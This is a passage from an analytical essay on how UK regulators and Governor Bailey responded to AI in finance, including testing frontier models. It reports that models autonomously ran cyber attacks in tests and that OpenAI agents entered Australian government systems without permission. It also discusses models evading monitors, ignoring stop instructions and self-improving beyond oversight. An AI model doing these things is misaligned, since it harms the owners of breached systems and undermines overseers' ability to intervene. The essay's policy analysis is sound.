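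The argument about definitions applies to a rule that covers "AI" in general, but not to a rule for a particular use, such as automated decisions on consumer credit. Such a rule could require every lender to test for bias before a model goes live, whatever technique the model used. The EU's draft law had a wide definition of AI and a short list of high-risk uses, and members of the forum thought the narrowness of that list might be useful elsewhere.

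Critics also point to uncertainty about how the rules apply. The forum's members called unclear regulation a significant barrier to adopting AI, and a quarter of firms in the 2022 survey complained of unclear rules. Uncertainty can lead a cautious bank to give up a better model while a bolder competitor goes ahead with less checking. Existing rules can also unintentionally hinder the use of AI. In the report the Bank of England published, forum members described an international requirement that banks use the same logic to grant credit as to calculate capital. Some banks had moved to AI for lending but not for capital, and members thought the framework might need to address this.

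Firms' practices are also likely to differ, because each firm chooses its own definitions of fairness and explainability. Two banks could buy the same model and reject the same applicant, but one might give her the main reasons while the other told her only that she had failed a credit check. Some variation is sensible, since a chatbot needs less scrutiny than a lending model, but it is harder to justify when the product and the risk are the same.

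Guidance could fix much of this without any AI-specific rules. The regulators could publish a worked example of a lending model and say what they would regard as reasonable steps or an adequate explanation. The forum's members had asked for case studies in February 2022, and many respondents to the discussion paper later wanted clarification. The Bank had said that it might issue guidance when firms struggled to apply the rules to a new technology, so its failure to do so by April 2024 is hard to justify by its own standard. MPs made a similar complaint in 2026.

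Guidance would help less with suppliers. Even if the PRA explains clearly what a bank should know about a model it buys, the bank may be unable to find it out, especially if it is a small customer of a large technology company. Breeden accepted in her speech that the regulators might eventually need to consider requirements that apply directly to model providers. Such requirements would depart from the 2024 policy, which holds financial firms responsible for the technology they use.

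## The policy under pressure and Bailey's own argument, 2025 to 2026

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. The committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that could expose customers and the financial system to serious harm. The regulators defended their policy and added to it during the year. Bailey, who had said little about AI in his own name, began to speak about models capable enough to threaten even a bank that does not use AI, a danger the 2024 policy did not address.

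### The committee's recommendations and the replies

The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who in a firm is responsible for any harm. It asked the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI. It also urged the Treasury to designate the cloud and AI suppliers that the financial sector depends on as critical third parties.

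Breeden and Woods sent the Bank's reply on 1 April, and the committee published it on 16 April with the replies from the FCA and the Treasury. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog that summarised all three, the Bank rejected the phrase "wait and see". It cited its 2023 principles on model risk, which it planned to build on in 2026, and said PRA supervisors would question firms about AI that year. The FPC had also asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The Treasury replied that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI.

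The Treasury's answer is correct but does not address the complaint, which was about how firms should apply those rules. The Bank had a better case, though much of its list was monitoring, research and conversations with firms, which is roughly what the MPs meant by waiting.

The committee wanted new guidance, but the FCA at first pointed to its 2024 *AI Update* and the Supercharged Sandbox, a service that provides computing power for firms to try out AI on real-world data. It came closer to meeting the committee's request only in October.

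The Bank accepted part of the recommendation on stress tests. Bailey (2026) later reminded the committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, of the promise in the 1 April letter to include AI scenarios in several kinds of cyber and operational test, including the FPC's system-wide cyber stress tests. Such a test can show whether banks would keep payments running during an AI-assisted attack. It would not cover herding by trading agents, which is closer to the shock that worried the MPs. The Bank was studying herding in its simulations, together with authorities abroad.

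Only the Treasury can designate a critical third party, so the Bank could do little more than say it remained committed to the regime. On 9 July Bailey told Hillier that he expected designations "in the next few days". He added that some important technology suppliers will fall below the threshold for designation, and that firms will have to manage their dependence on those suppliers themselves.

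### The FCA's review and its examples

In its April reply, the FCA had promised the Mills Review, a study of how AI might change retail finance into the 2030s and beyond. It published a review of AI in retail finance in early July, which Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) noted came after the MPs' criticism. Press reports differed on whether the review meant more regulation or no new rules. The FCA's next publication supports the reports of no new rules, at least for the near term.

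That publication was the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), dated 19 October, which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA drew them from its supervision, its contact with industry and the schemes through which it helps firms test AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), relaying a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the examples are meant to help firms apply the existing framework. Three months after the review, the FCA was still explaining its rules rather than adding to them.

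In the examples, the FCA urges firms to focus on consumer outcomes and resilience, according to Prickett (2026) in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*. O'Hanlon (2026), writing for insurers in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the FCA also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers. The survey published a week later supported that warning, since only about a quarter of firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI they bought.

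The FCA therefore met the committee's deadline with something like the case studies that the AI Public-Private Forum had requested in February 2022. Examples have less force than rules, because a firm does not commit a breach merely by departing from them. They still matter under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, because a manager who continued a practice the FCA had publicly described as poor would find it harder to argue that she took reasonable steps.

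In late November the FCA addressed AI agents. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the FCA's expectations for financial firms and also for technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. The wider audience is a real change, but publishing expectations does not extend the FCA's legal powers. A software company that sells a bank an agent for sorting complaints is probably outside those powers, while one whose own agent moves customers' savings between accounts may well need FCA authorisation.

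### Bailey's statements up to August 2026

In September 2025 Bailey was mainly interested in what AI could do for regulators. BusinessWorld's *Bank of England’s Bailey says AI can help regulators* quotes him telling an audience at the London School of Economics that "we've all got to invest heavily in data and data science". Supervisors collect huge amounts of information from firms, and he doubted that any of them used it as well as they could. He said the danger was having "the evidence in the building" and failing to use it. The following month he called for a pragmatic approach to AI. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* reports that he has linked Britain's hopes of growth to productivity gains from AI, while warning that investors may be overvaluing the companies involved.

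His emphasis changed after the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. City AM's *Bank of England* reports that he warned an audience in New York that the model could "crack" cybersecurity systems. On 25 June Hillier wrote to ask him about frontier AI and cyber security, and his reply of 9 July is the most detailed statement on AI that he has signed.

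In it, Bailey wrote that frontier models had planned and carried out cyber attacks on their own in test environments, but he did not think this proved they could reliably break into well-defended targets. They were also expensive to run at scale, and developers restricted the most powerful ones to trusted partners. He expected these limits to weaken, partly because similar abilities would spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. In a footnote he cited early evidence that AI was already speeding up parts of AI research, a point that became central to his argument in September.

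The letter also describes how AI could cause disruption without an attacker. If models find software flaws much faster, banks and their suppliers must install and check many more fixes, and each fix can break something. A bank that used to update its payment system once a month might have to do so every few days, with less time to test each update. If many banks rush to fix the same widely used software, they could suffer outages at the same time.

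Bailey's response began with existing rules. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had issued a joint statement on the steps firms should take under the current framework for operational resilience, which is already based on the assumption that disruption will happen. He then asked whether that framework was strict enough. The Bank was considering whether firms should be able to rebuild vital systems from bare machines, or keep a stand-in facility to provide a minimum service. These requirements would be tougher but still technology-neutral, and would also protect a firm against an ordinary hacker or a failed update.

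Five days later, on 14 July, he gave the annual Mansion House speech, *Growth and regulation* (Bailey, 2026), to the City of London's financial leaders. He criticised the habit of arguing over whether there is too much or too little regulation. He argued that regulators should first say what they want to achieve, then design rules that achieve it with the fewest side effects. For AI, he said the aim was its "safe, productive use".

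He gave the example of agents that buy or trade on someone's behalf. If a human broker exceeds his instructions, the law can often hold the broker responsible. Software has no legal personality, so perhaps the person or firm that uses it must be responsible for everything it does. But if a company always had to pay when an agent told to buy £10,000 of stock committed it to £100,000, it might restrict its agents so tightly that they lost much of their usefulness. Bailey did not choose an answer and said such questions were not for the Bank to settle, but he wanted somebody to start on them now.

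He was more definite about frontier AI and called for "much stronger co-ordination of testing" before models go into wide circulation. He wanted public authorities to test models first, and thought Britain was well placed to do so because of its AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. He said testing should then extend to the organisations that run essential national infrastructure. He wanted countries to co-ordinate their testing because none can isolate its computer systems from the rest of the world.

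He repeated the call on 23 July in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026), which was mostly a rebuttal of a claim that the Bank's own cyber defences were unsophisticated. On 31 August he took it to the G20 as chair of the FSB. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes his warning that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)* quotes his description of the models' growing autonomy and "threat capabilities", along with his concern about share prices. Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability* reports that he wants countries to work together on handling the release of new models.

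### The argument of September 2026

Until then Bailey had mostly discussed what criminals might do with a powerful model. In "Frontier AI and the question of governance", an article on the Bank's website dated 30 September, he considered whether people could keep control of the model itself. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, quotes it at length. His reasoning goes as follows:

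1. The most advanced models are improving themselves, through what he calls "recursive learning".
2. Unless people can intervene effectively, this comes to resemble "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself".
3. A powerful enough system in such a loop could leave society less able to oversee it, and the problem grows with the system's capability.
4. Intervention must therefore remain "both possible and effective".
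5. Rigorous testing, before and after a model's release, is a sensible way to start. A more formal regulatory framework may emerge later, but is not the right place to begin.

The opening premise is stronger than what Bailey had told Hillier in July, when he wrote in a footnote that developers were using models to speed up parts of their research, especially coding and evaluation. In that arrangement, people still decide what to build, and they can stop. A closed loop would require models to take over those decisions, or to work so fast that human approval became a formality. Bailey wrote only that the process "resembles" such a loop when effective intervention is missing. That is enough for his argument, because if a loop might form, it is sensible to make sure in advance that somebody can interrupt it.

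The move from intervention to testing is harder to defend. A test can reveal that a model evades its monitors or ignores an instruction to stop, but it does not give anyone the authority to delay the model's release, and intervention is ineffective without that authority. Testing after release also works less well for the open-weight models that Bailey mentioned in July. If a tester finds a dangerous ability in a model that runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

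*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) was the most striking headline about the article. The phrase "kill switch" does not appear in the passages Ingham quotes, and "intervention" covers much more than switching a model off. A developer could also pause training, remove a model's internet access or go back to an earlier version. *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) is closer to what Bailey wrote, though "trumps" suggests choosing testing over regulation, whereas he proposed testing before regulation.

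The phrase "kill switch" was already in the news for other reasons. In July a deputy governor had discussed switches that would halt AI trading during a market crisis, as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported. In September the government rejected a proposal for a legal power to block dangerous models in Britain. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government argued that such a power would achieve little if the same models remained available abroad. British testing would also achieve little if no other country acted on the results, so Bailey is right to insist on international co-ordination.

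### Testing without legal powers

Bailey's proposal depends heavily on developers' goodwill. The AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to show it. A company that fears a bad result could offer an early version, allow too little time or refuse. Serious testing also requires access to things the public never sees, such as the model without its safeguards and records of how the developer trained it. Even a company that cooperates fully can release the model despite a worrying report.

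Voluntary arrangements have some effect. In September OpenAI, another leading American developer, pulled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short on safety. Ingham notes that AI laboratories have disclosed a growing number of incidents in which their agents behaved unexpectedly, including one in which OpenAI's agents entered Australian government systems without permission. But outsiders learn of such cases largely because the companies choose to report them, and cannot tell how many go unreported. A company that delays a model for extra tests also risks losing customers to competitors that do not.

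There is a respectable case for waiting before writing laws. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that society now relies mainly on "faith in the frontier labs" for the automation of AI research to go well. It still opposes imposing standards yet, because policymakers might design them badly and because advanced AI will itself change which standards are feasible. A law passed in 2026 could require developers to keep running a particular test long after models had learned to pass it without being safe.

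That is a good reason not to fix the content of the tests in law, but a much weaker reason to leave participation voluntary. Parliament could require developers of the most capable models to submit them for testing, let a public body choose and update the tests, and allow that body to delay a release for a limited period if the results were bad. Such a law would not need a detailed theory of what makes a model safe. It would also suit Bailey's preference for starting from a purpose, because it would specify what the public needs to find out and leave the engineering to the companies. British law could not bind a developer that stayed out of Britain, so he would still need the international agreement he has asked for.

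### Firms that use AI and companies that build it

Bailey supports binding rules and compulsory tests for banks and insurers that use AI. He wrote in a letter to the *Daily Mail* that the Bank requires banks to "prove to us" that they can detect and recover from attacks. Banks do this through stress tests and penetration tests, in which experts try to break into their systems. For companies that build frontier models, Bailey would start with testing and leave formal regulation for later.

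Part of the difference comes from his job, because the Bank has powers over banks and almost none over AI developers. If the Treasury designated a developer as a critical third party, the regulators could oversee the services it supplies to finance, but not its decision to train a more powerful model. The FSB's work under Bailey is similarly limited. In June it consulted on twelve sound practices for the financial sector to follow in adopting AI responsibly.

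Rules for firms that use AI can still put some pressure on developers. The PRA could tell banks not to use a frontier model for important work unless an independent body had tested it, which would give developers who wanted banks as customers a reason to cooperate. This would also help with lending models that banks buy from suppliers. It would do little about cyber attacks, because attackers can use models that no bank has bought.

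In both cases, Bailey wants to establish what outcome society needs and to avoid detailed rules that obscure it, as he did at the FCA in 2019. He also uses the word "regulation" broadly. At the Mansion House he said that the best regulation in this area involves "working together to facilitate an agreed positive outcome", and voluntary testing would count as regulation in that sense. There is therefore little conflict between his call in July to tackle AI's regulatory problems promptly and his view eleven weeks later that a formal framework was the wrong place to start.

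Bailey's position on compulsion is less consistent. The Bank tests banks' defences without needing their consent, because a failure would harm people who had no say in the matter. Bailey makes the same point about frontier models when he warns that their risks cross borders and threaten the whole financial system. In his July speech and letters, he does not explain why regulators should rely on a developer's consent when they do not rely on a bank's. Breeden had gone a little further in an October 2024 speech, when she accepted that regulators might eventually need requirements for model providers. *New winds blowing*, a commentary on her speech by the law firm Slaughter and May, picked out that passage as one of the most interesting.
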